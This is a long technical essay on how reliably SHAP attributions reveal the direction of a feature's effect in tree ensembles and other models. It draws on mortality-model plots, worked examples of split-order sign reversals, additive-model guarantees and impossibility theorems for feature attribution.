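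A linear model's coefficients are an easy way to read the direction of an effect, but they can be misleading, as a simulation in *Explainable AI for Trees* shows. Lundberg and colleagues kept the real features of the mortality data but simulated the outcomes, changing the effect of body mass index in steps from a straight line to a curve. As the curve grew, a linear model put more weight on features that had no effect in the simulation, because they were correlated with body mass index and could compensate for the curve the model couldn't fit. Tree ensembles also predicted better than linear models and neural networks on both medical datasets. If SHAP can show what a tree ensemble has learned, a doctor can use the more accurate model and still interpret it.

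### The summary plot

A SHAP summary plot has one row for each feature, with the most important feature, measured by average absolute SHAP value, at the top. Each row has one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is the person's SHAP value for that feature, and its color shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Where many people have similar SHAP values, the dots pile up and the row gets thicker.

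If the dots in a row run from blue on the left to red on the right, high values of the feature go with higher predicted risk. In the mortality model, age has this pattern and is the most important feature. For sex, women are red and men are blue, and the blue dots lie to the right, which Lundberg and colleagues read as a higher mortality risk for men.

The plot also separates the size of an effect from how many people it affects, which a bar chart of average importance can't do. If an abnormal blood test adds 1 to the log death rate and 2% of people have one, the SHAP values are +0.98 for those people and −0.02 for everyone else, and their average size is about 0.04. A feature that moves everyone's prediction by 0.1 would rank higher in the bar chart, although the blood test nearly triples the risk of the people it affects. Many laboratory tests in the mortality model have long tails of dots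 to the right and none to the left. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

According to the preprint, the summary plot shows the magnitude, prevalence and direction of a feature's effect. *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), an announcement from the Allen School, where Lundberg took his doctorate, likewise presents exact explanations of single predictions as a way to understand a model's global behavior. However, the direction is unclear when red and blue dots are mixed on both sides of zero. The feature may then have a curved effect, or its effect may depend on other features, and the summary plot can't show which.

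### The dependence plot

The SHAP dependence plot gives more detail. It shows a feature's values on the horizontal axis and its SHAP values on the vertical axis. The usual rule for reading it, given in an article by Dillon and colleagues in the SHAP documentation, is that if the dots rise from left to right, a larger value of the feature means a higher prediction.

In the plot for systolic blood pressure, the SHAP values climb beyond a turning point. Lundberg and colleagues note that medical research had already found such a turning point, and they find another in the kidney model. These matches are encouraging because nobody specified the turning points in advance. But they test this way of reading the plots only where the answer was already known, and a plot with a plausible error would have looked just as convincing.

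Many people in the data have a systolic blood pressure of 180, and their SHAP values for it differ widely. An ordinary partial dependence plot would average out this variation. Coloring the dots by age explains much of it, because younger people tend to have higher SHAP values than older people at the same high blood pressure. Lundberg and colleagues take this to mean that high blood pressure matters more in the young. They suggest that it is less surprising in old people, and that it may need time to cause fatal complications.

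The SHAP package can automatically choose a coloring feature that seems to explain the vertical scatter, but this only suggests an interaction. SHAP's *NHANES I Survival Model*, a notebook that reproduces a version of the mortality example, recommends checking the SHAP interaction values to see whether the interaction is really in the model.

### Splitting the blood-pressure plot in two

Lundberg and colleagues use SHAP interaction values to replace the blood-pressure plot with two plots. For each person, the SHAP value of blood pressure is the sum of its main effect and its interaction values with the 78 other features. The first plot shows only the main effect against blood pressure. It has the same turning point as the original but almost none of the vertical scatter. The second plot shows the interaction value of blood pressure and age on the vertical axis. The dots separate by age, and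 this one interaction accounts for most of the scatter in the original plot.

The interaction values in the second plot are corrections to the main effect. An old person with high blood pressure can therefore have a negative interaction value even if high blood pressure raises their predicted risk. For example, if the main effect of a high reading is +0.5 and the interaction value with age is −0.1, the SHAP value of blood pressure is +0.4, assuming no other interactions.

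As in the fever-and-cough example, SHAP assigns half of the interaction between age and blood pressure to age, so the original dependence plot understates how much the effect of blood pressure differs between young and old people. If the model has only pairwise interactions, doubling the interaction values gives the full difference.

Lundberg and colleagues used the same method for sex and age, plotting the interaction values of the two features against age, with men and women in different colors. They found that the difference in risk between men and women is largest at age 60, and suggest that heart disease in men around that age may be the reason. The summary plot had not shown this peak clearly because men have a higher risk at every age.

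A made-up example shows how to get from the interaction values to the difference in risk. Suppose the main effect of sex is +0.2 for men and −0.2 for women, a difference of 0.4. If the interaction values at age 60 are +0.05 for men and −0.05 for women, doubling them adds 0.2 to the difference, so men's log death rate is 0.6 higher in total. If the interaction values have the opposite signs at another age, the difference is only 0.2, but men still have the higher risk.

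In these data, "age 60" means that a person was 60 at the examination, and the deaths could have occurred up to two decades later. The result also depends on the logarithmic scale. In the made-up example, men's death rate is 1.8 times women's at 60 and 1.2 times women's at the other age. If 1% of the 60-year-old women and 5% of the women at the other age die each year, being male adds about 0.8 percentage points at 60 and about 1 point at the other age, so the absolute difference is larger at the other age even though the relative difference is larger at 60. A hospital that wants to know at which age the most additional deaths occur needs the absolute difference. High blood pressure could also have a larger relative effect in the young and still cause more deaths among the old.

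In the kidney model, Lundberg and colleagues highlight an interaction between white blood cells and blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A high white blood cell count raises the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen is also high. Because white blood cell counts rise with inflammation, Lundberg and colleagues take the interaction as support for the hypothesis that inflammation and high blood urea nitrogen together speed up the loss of kidney function. The plot supports a claim about the model, but it only gives a reason to study the medical hypothesis, because sicker patients may have high values of both for other reasons.

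### What the benchmarks tested

*Explainable AI for Trees* supports the plots with three kinds of evidence. The largest is a benchmark that uses 21 metrics to compare SHAP with other explanation methods across several types of tree model.

Three of the metrics are running time, local accuracy and consistency. The other 18 test the explanations by changing the inputs. One keeps the features with the most positive attributions in a row and replaces the others with their averages. The model then makes a new prediction, which should stay high if the method has correctly found the features that raise it. Other metrics keep the features with the most negative attributions, or those with the largest attributions regardless of sign. Each of these three tests has a counterpart that removes the top features instead of keeping them. Lundberg and colleagues run each of the resulting six tests with three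 kinds of replacement value: the average, a value from a random training row, and a value estimated from the remaining features.

Tree SHAP did better than the alternatives across these metrics taken together. The result is relevant to direction because a method that regularly got the signs wrong would do badly on the tests that use positive and negative features. But the tests compare a feature's actual value with a replacement. For a patient with a blood pressure of 180, they can show that 180 gives a higher prediction than an average reading. They don't measure the slope of the curve, so they don't show whether 190 would give a higher prediction than 180. The scores are also averages over many rows, so a method can have the best score and still get the sign wrong for some people.

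As in the test on airline tweets, the metrics that replace features with values from random rows favor methods that fill in unknown features the same way, as marginal SHAP does. The metrics that use estimated replacements account for correlations, so they are a useful check. None of the 21 metrics scores the interaction values, so the benchmark does not directly support the claims about interactions between age and blood pressure or between age and sex.

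The second kind of evidence is a user study, broader than the earlier one with a single tree. Lundberg and colleagues gave people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a "sickness score" that depended on fever and cough, and asked them to divide it among the patient's symptoms. The study covered 12 scenarios, with three patients for each of four scoring rules. SHAP matched the participants' consensus in all 12, while the Saabas method differed from it in several.

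One of these scenarios shows why agreement with people isn't evidence of direction. Under one rule, fever adds 2 points, cough adds 2 points, and having only one of them adds another 6. A patient with both symptoms therefore scores 4, and a patient with only a fever scores 8. For the patient with both, SHAP compares the score with a healthy person's score of 0. Cough adds 8 points if it comes first and takes away 4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, +2, and fever's is the same. The participants chose the same division. But a reader who took the +2 to mean that the cough raises this patient's score would get the direction wrong, because without the cough the score would go up from 4 to 8.

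The third test concerns feature selection, which means finding the features that an outcome truly depends on. Ranking features by the average size of their SHAP values detected these dependencies better than older measures of importance did. This supports using SHAP to choose which features to examine more closely. But the ranking ignores the signs of the SHAP values, so it would be the same if every sign were reversed.

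*Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*, a 2022 follow-up from the same group, applies Tree SHAP to further mortality models and justifies this partly by a theoretical property, consistency. It describes consistency as a guarantee that unambiguously more important features get higher SHAP values. But consistency only concerns comparisons between two models, so it doesn't guarantee that a rising dependence plot means a rising output.

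### When the slope of the plot is the model's direction

There is one class of models for which the usual reading of a dependence plot is provably right. In an additive model, the output is

$$f(x)=c+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_M(x_M),$$

where each $f_k$ is a curve for a single feature. With marginal SHAP, a known feature contributes $f_k(x_k)$ to $v(S)$ and an unknown one contributes the average of its curve, $\mathbb E[f_k(X_k)]$. When feature $i$ becomes known, only its own term changes:

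$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb E[f_i(X_i)].$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$. The change is the same in every order, so it is also the average over all orders, and

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb E[f_i(X_i)].$$

The dependence plot is therefore the curve $f_i$, moved up or down by a constant. If the SHAP value rises by 0.3 between two blood pressures, the model's output rises by exactly 0.3 for anyone whose blood pressure changes from the first to the second and whose other features stay the same. The features don't have to be independent for this to hold. With conditional SHAP, the argument fails when features are correlated, because knowing a person's blood pressure also changes the averages of the other features' curves.

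Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves a version of this for tree ensembles. If every tree that splits on a feature splits on no other feature, the feature's SHAP dependence plot matches its partial dependence plot except for a vertical shift. The proof covers both marginal SHAP and path-dependent Tree SHAP. Because there is only one feature in each of these trees, local accuracy determines its SHAP value. The other trees contribute nothing to that value, so they can contain any number of interactions among the remaining features.

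Mayer illustrates the result with 82,017 synthetic insurance claims by injured workers. He trained one XGBoost model with only one split per tree, which makes it additive in all ten features. In this model, being female raises the expected claim by about 38% (0.32 on the log scale), whatever the other features are. In a second model, he allowed interactions among eight features but kept sex and the date of the accident additive. The SHAP and partial dependence plots were parallel for those two features only. The other dependence plots had vertical scatter.

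In an additive model, marginal SHAP gives two people with the same blood pressure the same SHAP value for it, so visible scatter at a given blood pressure proves that the model is not additive in blood pressure. The absence of scatter is weaker evidence that the model is additive, because two features that always rise and fall together can interact without producing any.

The mortality model fails the check, as the scatter at a blood pressure of 180 shows, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its blood-pressure plot. The plot of main effects is better evidence of direction. If the model has no interactions among three or more features, the marginal SHAP main effect of blood pressure equals its partial dependence minus the average prediction. Its slope is then the model's average slope over everyone in the data, though some individuals may have a slope of the opposite sign.

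People who need a reliable direction of effect can build it into the model before training. XGBoost and similar libraries let users keep chosen features out of all interactions, as Mayer did, and force the output never to fall as a given feature rises. If a feature has both constraints, its dependence plot will never fall either.

### The developers' warnings about causes

These results don't establish whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would lengthen their life. SHAP's notebook on the mortality data calls its results a proof of concept and advises against acting on them as medical insights, partly because nobody had checked the measurements against current laboratory tests.

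Dillon and colleagues go further, arguing that SHAP is generally the wrong tool for choosing a policy unless the analyst deals with confounding or the features come from an experiment. Their simulated subscription business, in which the SHAP plot showed the opposite of discounts' true effect, also illustrates how much a better method can correct.

Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts both the feature of interest and the outcome from the other features, then measures the relationship between the two sets of prediction errors. For advertising, which had a rising SHAP plot but no true effect, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). It worked because the data contained everything that influenced both advertising and renewal. For discounts, the method estimated a large negative effect when the true effect was slightly positive. The data didn't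 include customers' need for the product, and no reanalysis of the other features could make up for that. In such cases, Dillon and colleagues recommend randomized experiments or natural situations that come close to them.

They also describe an error unrelated to missing data. Sales calls made customers more likely to renew, partly by increasing their total interactions with the company. Because the model used both features, much of the calls' effect appeared under total interactions, and the SHAP plot understated the benefit of a call. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect. The mortality model could understate the harm of high blood pressure in the same way. If high blood pressure damages the kidneys, and one of the 79 features is a test that detects the damage, some of the harm will appear in the plot for that test.

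## Two trees with the same predictions and opposite SHAP signs

Path-dependent Tree SHAP values depend on the order in which a tree splits on its features, as well as on the tree's predictions. This undermines reading a SHAP plot as a description of the model, because that reading assumes the values depend only on the predictions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the split order alone reverses the sign of a feature's SHAP value.

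### The example

The example has 2,500 training rows and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which can be low or high. The model predicts 10 if the features match and −5 if they don't:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 500 rows, prediction 10 | 250 rows, prediction −5 |
| $x_1$ high | 250 rows, prediction −5 | 1,500 rows, prediction 10 |

The features are correlated. Of the rows with a low $x_1$, two thirds also have a low $x_2$, compared with 30% of all rows.

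Two trees make these predictions. One splits on $x_1$ first and then on $x_2$ in both branches, and the other splits in the reverse order. Each tree has four leaves, one for each cell of the table, so both give the same prediction for every possible row.

Consider a row in which both features are low. Its prediction is 10 and the average prediction is 7, so the two SHAP values must add up to 3. To find them, the algorithm needs an estimate of the prediction when only one feature is known. In the tree that starts with $x_1$, it gets these estimates as follows:

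- If only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm follows the low branch to a node with 750 training rows. Of these, 500 go on to the leaf with 10 and 250 to the leaf with −5, so the estimate is $(500\times10-250\times5)/750=5$.
- If only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm follows both branches of the top split, with weights of $750/2500=0.3$ and $1750/2500=0.7$. Taking the low branch for $x_2$ on each side leads to 10 and −5, so the estimate is $0.3\times10-0.7\times5=-0.5$.

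Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(5-7)+(10+0.5)\bigr]=4.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(-0.5-7)+(10-5)\bigr]=-1.25.$$

In the tree that starts with $x_2$, the two estimates are swapped, so $x_1$ gets −1.25 and $x_2$ gets 4.25. Someone explaining the first tree would report that $x_1$ raised the prediction and $x_2$ lowered it, and would report the opposite for the second tree, even though both trees give the same prediction for every input.

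The training data gives no reason to prefer either tree. The two features play identical roles, so a first split on either one reduces the error by the same amount, and software might break the tie arbitrarily, for example by column order.

### Where the sign comes from

Path-dependent Tree SHAP was meant to approximate conditional SHAP. For that, the algorithm needs the probability that a row reaches a given leaf, given the known features $x_S$. If the splits on the way to the leaf are $A_1,\dots,A_K$, this probability is a product with one factor for each split,

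$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(A_k\mid A_1,\dots,A_{k-1},x_S).$$

The factors for known features are 1 or 0. For unknown features, the algorithm leaves out $x_S$ and uses $P(A_k\mid A_1,\dots,A_{k-1})$, the share of training rows reaching that split that took the branch. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue. A known feature can affect the estimate for an unknown one only if the tree has already split on the known feature.

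In the tree that splits on $x_1$ first, knowing $x_1$ correctly changes the estimated share of rows with a low $x_2$ from 30% to two thirds. But because $x_1$ comes first, knowing $x_2$ leaves the estimated share of rows with a low $x_1$ at 30%. The algorithm therefore treats the top feature as conditional SHAP would and the lower one as marginal SHAP would.

Marginal SHAP on the same 2,500 rows gives the same values for both trees. With $x_1$ fixed at low, 750 background rows have a low $x_2$ and a prediction of 10, and 1,750 have a high $x_2$ and a prediction of −5, so the average is −0.5. Fixing $x_2$ instead gives the same average, so each feature gets a SHAP value of 1.5. The order of the splits doesn't affect this result because the calculation uses the model's outputs.

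Exact conditional SHAP also gives 1.5 to each feature:

| Method | Estimate with $x_1$ known | Estimate with $x_2$ known | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Total interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ at the top | 5 | −0.5 | 4.25 | −1.25 | 12.5 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ at the top | −0.5 | 5 | −1.25 | 4.25 | 12.5 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 18 |
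| Conditional, either tree | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP both give $x_1$ a value of 1.5 because the example is symmetric, although they give interactions of different sizes. Path-dependent SHAP gives $x_1$ a value of 4.25 or −1.25, depending on the tree.

More data would not help. Liu and colleagues prove that as the number of rows grows, the share, here 500 out of 750, converges to its true value of two thirds and the SHAP value stays at 4.25.

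### The bias as an estimate of conditional SHAP

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, call path-dependent Tree SHAP "highly biased when features are dependent". For categorical features, they propose taking all the training rows that match the known values and finding the share that falls in each leaf. In Liu and colleagues' example, 750 rows have a low $x_2$, and 500 of them fall in the leaf with value 10, so the estimate is 5 for either tree. In their experiments, Amoukou and colleagues first sort each continuous feature into ten bins so that enough rows match.

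The encoding of a categorical feature can also reverse a sign. Tree software often encodes a three-category feature as two or three columns of zeros and ones, and analysts then add up the columns' SHAP values. In a simulation, the sign of this sum differed between two common encodings and was often wrong when compared with the SHAP value of the original feature. Even exact conditional SHAP has this problem, because its formula counts each column as a separate feature. Treating the columns as a single feature solves the problem.

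Zhou and colleagues used simulations to measure how far Tree SHAP's feature importances were from the true conditional ones. They divided the squared error by the squared size of the true values. In a linear model with 13 features, the resulting error was 0.004 when the features were independent or had a correlation of 0.4, but 0.151 when the correlation was 0.9. Assuming independence, as marginal SHAP does, gave an error of 0.160 at that correlation, so Tree SHAP was barely closer to the true conditional importances. In a model with interactions, Tree SHAP did somewhat better than assuming independence, with an error of 0.179 compared with 0.260. These figures are only a rough guide because Zhou and colleagues compared average absolute SHAP values with importances based on variance, and the two can differ even if every SHAP value is right.

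Two features in the linear simulation show the bias more directly. The model didn't use them, but they were correlated with features it did use. At a correlation of 0.9, their true conditional shares of the importance were 5.5% and 3.7%, but Tree SHAP gave them less than 0.1% each. If a tree never splits on a feature, path-dependent Tree SHAP gives that feature zero for that tree, as marginal SHAP does. So unlike conditional SHAP, it doesn't reliably credit features for the information they carry about other features.

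### A ranking that depends on a near tie

An exact tie between two trees is rare in real data. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) give an example with no exact tie and no symmetry between the features. They worked at Discover Financial Services, an American lender. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so the ranking of features for a single applicant matters.

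The model predicts 2.03 if $x_2$ is low. If $x_2$ is high, it predicts 1 for a low $x_1$ and 2 for a high $x_1$. Both features are low in 33% of rows and high in 39%. Another 27% have a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, and the remaining 1% have a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first needs only one more split, on $x_1$, while a tree that splits on $x_1$ first needs a split on $x_2$ on each side.

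The SHAP values for the 27% of rows with a prediction of 1 are:

| Method | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ at the top | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ at the top | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

If the output were a credit score, these applicants would have the lowest score, and the main reason based on SHAP values would be $x_1$ in one tree and $x_2$ in the other. A tree-growing algorithm could easily produce either tree, because the first split leaves a variance of 0.158 with $x_1$ at the top and 0.160 with $x_2$. A slightly different training sample could reverse that order.

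Filom and colleagues describe this as a failure of implementation invariance, the requirement that two models with identical outputs get identical explanations. The older Saabas method also violates this requirement. Marginal and conditional SHAP satisfy it.

### Averaging over many trees

Tree ensembles contain hundreds of trees, and their SHAP values are sums over the trees, so the errors could cancel. In Liu and colleagues' example, they cancel if an ensemble averages the two trees, because the average of 4.25 and −1.25 is 1.5. But if every tree starts with the same feature, averaging does not remove the error. Each tree tends to put the most useful split at the top, so there is no reason to expect an even mix of trees starting with each feature.

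Liu and colleagues tested this on XGBoost models with up to 1,000 trees. In each of 100 repetitions, they simulated two features with a correlation of 0.3 and an outcome that depended on both features and their product, then compared path-dependent SHAP values with the exact marginal SHAP values of the same model. The path-dependent error didn't shrink as the number of rows increased, whereas the error of marginal SHAP estimated from background rows fell substantially. In a version with eight features, path-dependent SHAP did noticeably worse when the correlation was 0.7. It was reliable with uncorrelated features, but still less accurate than marginal SHAP with the full background, because the branch shares deep in a tree come from only a few rows.

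They also trained XGBoost models on 96 public datasets and split each model into main effects and interactions, once with marginal averages and once with path-dependent ones. In 33 datasets, the two versions differed by more than 30% in the average size of an important component. Marginal averages based on 50 background rows differed from the full-data version by more than 30% in 18 datasets, and those based on 100 rows did so in 9.

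These experiments show that averaging over trees doesn't remove the problem, but they measured the size of the errors, not how often the sign was wrong. They also used marginal SHAP as the reference, so part of the difference could arise because path-dependent SHAP estimates a different quantity.

The two versions can disagree about an interaction, as they do for one of Liu and colleagues' models, which uses American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the marginal version, the interaction between age and family role slightly raises the prediction for husbands of prime working age, but is close to zero or slightly negative for wives. In the path-dependent version, it is zero for both, which would suggest that age affects the prediction equally for husbands and wives in that age range.

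### The case for the path-dependent version

Speed is the strongest argument for path-dependent Tree SHAP. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on a model with 20 trees of depth 5, explaining 8,000 rows with the same rows as background. Path-dependent Tree SHAP took 0.09 seconds, and the SHAP package's algorithm for marginal SHAP took 295 seconds. Path-dependent Tree SHAP also doesn't require the user to choose a background sample.

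People who want conditional SHAP have few good alternatives. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing it exactly from the rows of a dataset is #P-hard in general, so a fast algorithm that works for every dataset is unlikely to exist. Chen and colleagues argue that, for some purposes, an imperfect approximation of conditional SHAP may be better than switching to marginal SHAP. This argument is weaker for the path-dependent version than for other approximations, because that version's errors depend on the tree's layout and it gives no credit to features the trees don't use.

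For marginal SHAP, newer algorithms have removed much of the speed advantage. Liu and colleagues' own method, FastPD, took 1.26 seconds in the same test. It records which background rows would reach each leaf if the tree ignored some of its splits, and reuses those records for every row it explains. The amount of computation grows exponentially with tree depth, so FastPD suits the shallow trees of most boosted models better than very deep ones.

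Filom and colleagues show that some ensembles don't need a background sample for marginal SHAP either. A feature's marginal SHAP value comes only from the trees that split on it, and each tree involves only the features it uses. In their models from CatBoost, a library for boosted trees, the average tree used between 6 and 7.5 of the 28 to 81 features in each dataset. CatBoost also applies the same split to every node on a level, so a tree's leaves form a complete grid, and the row counts in the leaves are enough to calculate marginal SHAP values over the entire training set. For a model with 1,000 trees and 10 million training rows, the preparation took 51 seconds on one processor core, and explaining 100 rows then took 0.07 seconds.

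An ordinary tree may not store enough information to compute marginal SHAP values. In Filom and colleagues' example, the tree that starts with $x_2$ puts all rows with a low $x_2$ in one leaf, so it has no record of how many of them have a low $x_1$. For such trees, that number has to come from background rows. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 rows and checking that the results barely change with 200.

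## A U-shaped effect: what the sign of one attribution says about changing the feature

Marginal SHAP values don't depend on the order of a tree's splits, but even an exact SHAP value can have the opposite sign to the effect of raising the feature. A model with one feature is enough to show this. Take $f(x)=x^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 1. There is only one feature to credit, so its SHAP value is the whole difference between the prediction and the average:

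$$\phi(x)=x^2-1.$$

The slope of the model at $x$ is $2x$.

| $x$ | Prediction | SHAP value | Slope | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | +3 | −4 | Output falls |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1 | Output falls |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | +1 | Output rises |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 | Output rises |
| 2 | 4 | +3 | +4 | Output rises |

The SHAP value is negative at $x=0.5$, where raising $x$ raises the output, and positive at $x=-2$, where raising $x$ lowers it. Any two points $-x$ and $x$, such as −2 and 2, have the same SHAP value but opposite slopes. Since the two points are equally common, the sign of the SHAP value matches the sign of the slope for exactly half of the data, which is no better than chance.

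The complications from earlier sections don't arise here, because with a single feature there are no interactions or correlations, and marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The sign of the attribution shows whether the prediction is above or below the average, not how the prediction would change if the feature changed.

Suppose a mortality model predicts a high risk for both very thin and very heavy people. A very thin person then gets a positive SHAP value for body mass index, even though a lower body mass index would raise this person's predicted risk. The plus sign therefore doesn't show that reducing the feature would reduce the prediction.

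A SHAP value of zero is just as easy to misread. At $x=1$ the SHAP value is 0, but the output is rising with a slope of 2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 2021 paper on eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio for survival.

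A SHAP dependence plot of $x^2$ would show the U shape correctly, since the model is additive. A summary plot would be less helpful, because the highest and lowest values of $x$ would both appear on the right.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule, whether "plus means up" or a cleverer one, can reliably recover the direction of a feature's effect from a row's attributions if the model could be any member of a moderately rich class. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which they call completeness and linearity.

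A method is complete if the attributions for a row add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background $\mu$:

$$\sum_j\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

For SHAP, this is local accuracy under another name. A method is linear if, in an additive model $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own curve were the whole model:

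$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j).$$

Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the row, then multiplies it by the change in the feature's value. Conditional SHAP is linear in this sense only if the features are independent.

The theorem treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output rises as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and the alternative is that it falls. The person running the test sees only the attributions for one row and applies a rule $h$, which turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

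Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, in the worst case among all the models whose output rises. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects the null hypothesis, in the worst case among all the models whose output falls. Somebody who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis 70% of the time has a specificity of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.7. For every complete and linear method, and for every rule $h$, the theorem is that

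$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

So no rule can beat guessing on both counts at once. The same bound holds for other local questions, such as whether changing the feature changes the output at all.

The model class must contain models that have the behavior in question near the row and continue linearly on either side. The background must also contain some values outside that neighborhood. ReLU networks of ordinary size, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this first condition, but a class containing only linear models doesn't.

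Tree ensembles don't meet the condition as written, because their outputs move in steps. But the idea behind the proof works with steps too, and two small trees are enough to show it. Suppose that $x$ is the only feature, that its values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that the row to explain has $x=0.1$:

| Range of $x$ | Share of rows | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.1 | 45% | −1.3125 | −1.1875 |
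| −0.1 to 0.2 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 5% | 1 | −1 |
| Above 0.3 | 35% | −1.3125 | −1.1875 |

Both trees predict 0 at $x=0.1$ and have an average prediction of −1, so the SHAP value is +1 in each. Raising $x$ to 0.25 raises the output of Tree A to 1 and lowers the output of Tree B to −1. A rule based only on this SHAP value must treat the two trees alike. If it rejects "the output rises" with probability 0.7, it does so wrongly for Tree A and correctly for Tree B, so its specificity is at most 0.3 and its sensitivity at most 0.7.

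The odd-looking numbers in the outer leaves change the average output, and so the attribution, without changing the model's behavior near the row. Any local behavior can therefore occur with any attribution. A model that uses only feature $j$ shows the same thing when there are more features, since completeness and linearity then force the attribution of $j$ to equal the prediction minus the average. Two models can also be identical near a row and have very different attributions there because they differ elsewhere.

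Specificity and sensitivity here are worst cases over a whole class of models. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that someone who knows only the attributions, and that the model belongs to the class, has no guarantee of doing better than chance. The theorem doesn't imply that SHAP signs are wrong half the time in models that people actually train.

It also applies to the attributions of one row. At $x=0.25$, the SHAP value is +2 in Tree A and 0 in Tree B, so comparing two rows is enough to tell the trees apart. This comparison is harder in models with many interacting features, because the rows usually differ in other features too.

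### How often the sign is wrong

To look beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues study a simple class of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $n\ge2$ and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that if the background average of $x^n$ is between ½ and 1, any complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ differs in sign from the slope with probability between 25% and 50%.

The calculation is easy for $n=2$ and a background in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.75. The SHAP value at $x=1$ is

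$$(a-1)-0.75a=0.25a-1,$$

which is positive only if $a$ is above 4. The slope is $2a-1$, which is positive if $a$ is above 0.5. For any $a$ between 0.5 and 4, raising $x$ raises the output while the SHAP value is negative, and a standard normal draw lands in that range about 31% of the time.

They then tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random starts and drew 20 test examples. The networks for the four tabular classification tasks had average accuracies between 80% and 100%, so they generally worked.

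To find the true direction for a feature, they made 20 copies of the example, moved the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and compared the model's average output above and below the feature's starting value. They then predicted "up" whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, testing 40 thresholds. They also used the attribution's absolute value to predict whether the model responded to the feature at all. In the tabular tests, they calculated SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, using 100 background samples and 500 sampled feature subsets.

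SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the row) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but sometimes failed too. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular tasks were easier because their networks had learned fairly simple functions. Results were similar when they varied $p$, the share of the range over which they moved the feature, from 1% to 50%.

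The experiments used ordinary trained models, so they are stronger evidence than the theorem for anyone who interprets the sign of an attribution for a single prediction. They did not include tree ensembles, so they are weaker evidence about those, and they did not test dependence plots.

### Asking the model directly

Restricted classes of models can be exceptions to the theorem. In a linear model, you can infer the sign of the coefficient from the sign of a SHAP value if you know whether the feature is above or below its average. The direction is also clear in additive models and in models constrained to increase with a feature, both described earlier.

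For very small changes in a smooth model, the gradient is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a small enough neighborhood it can detect whether the model is sensitive to a feature with perfect sensitivity and specificity, while complete and linear methods still have no guarantee there. The gradient is little help with trees, because a tree's output is flat between splits and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

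A more general solution is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output of a model can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ evaluations at random points, Bilodeau and colleagues get a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

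With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For 10 features, such as 10 pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations at the same settings.

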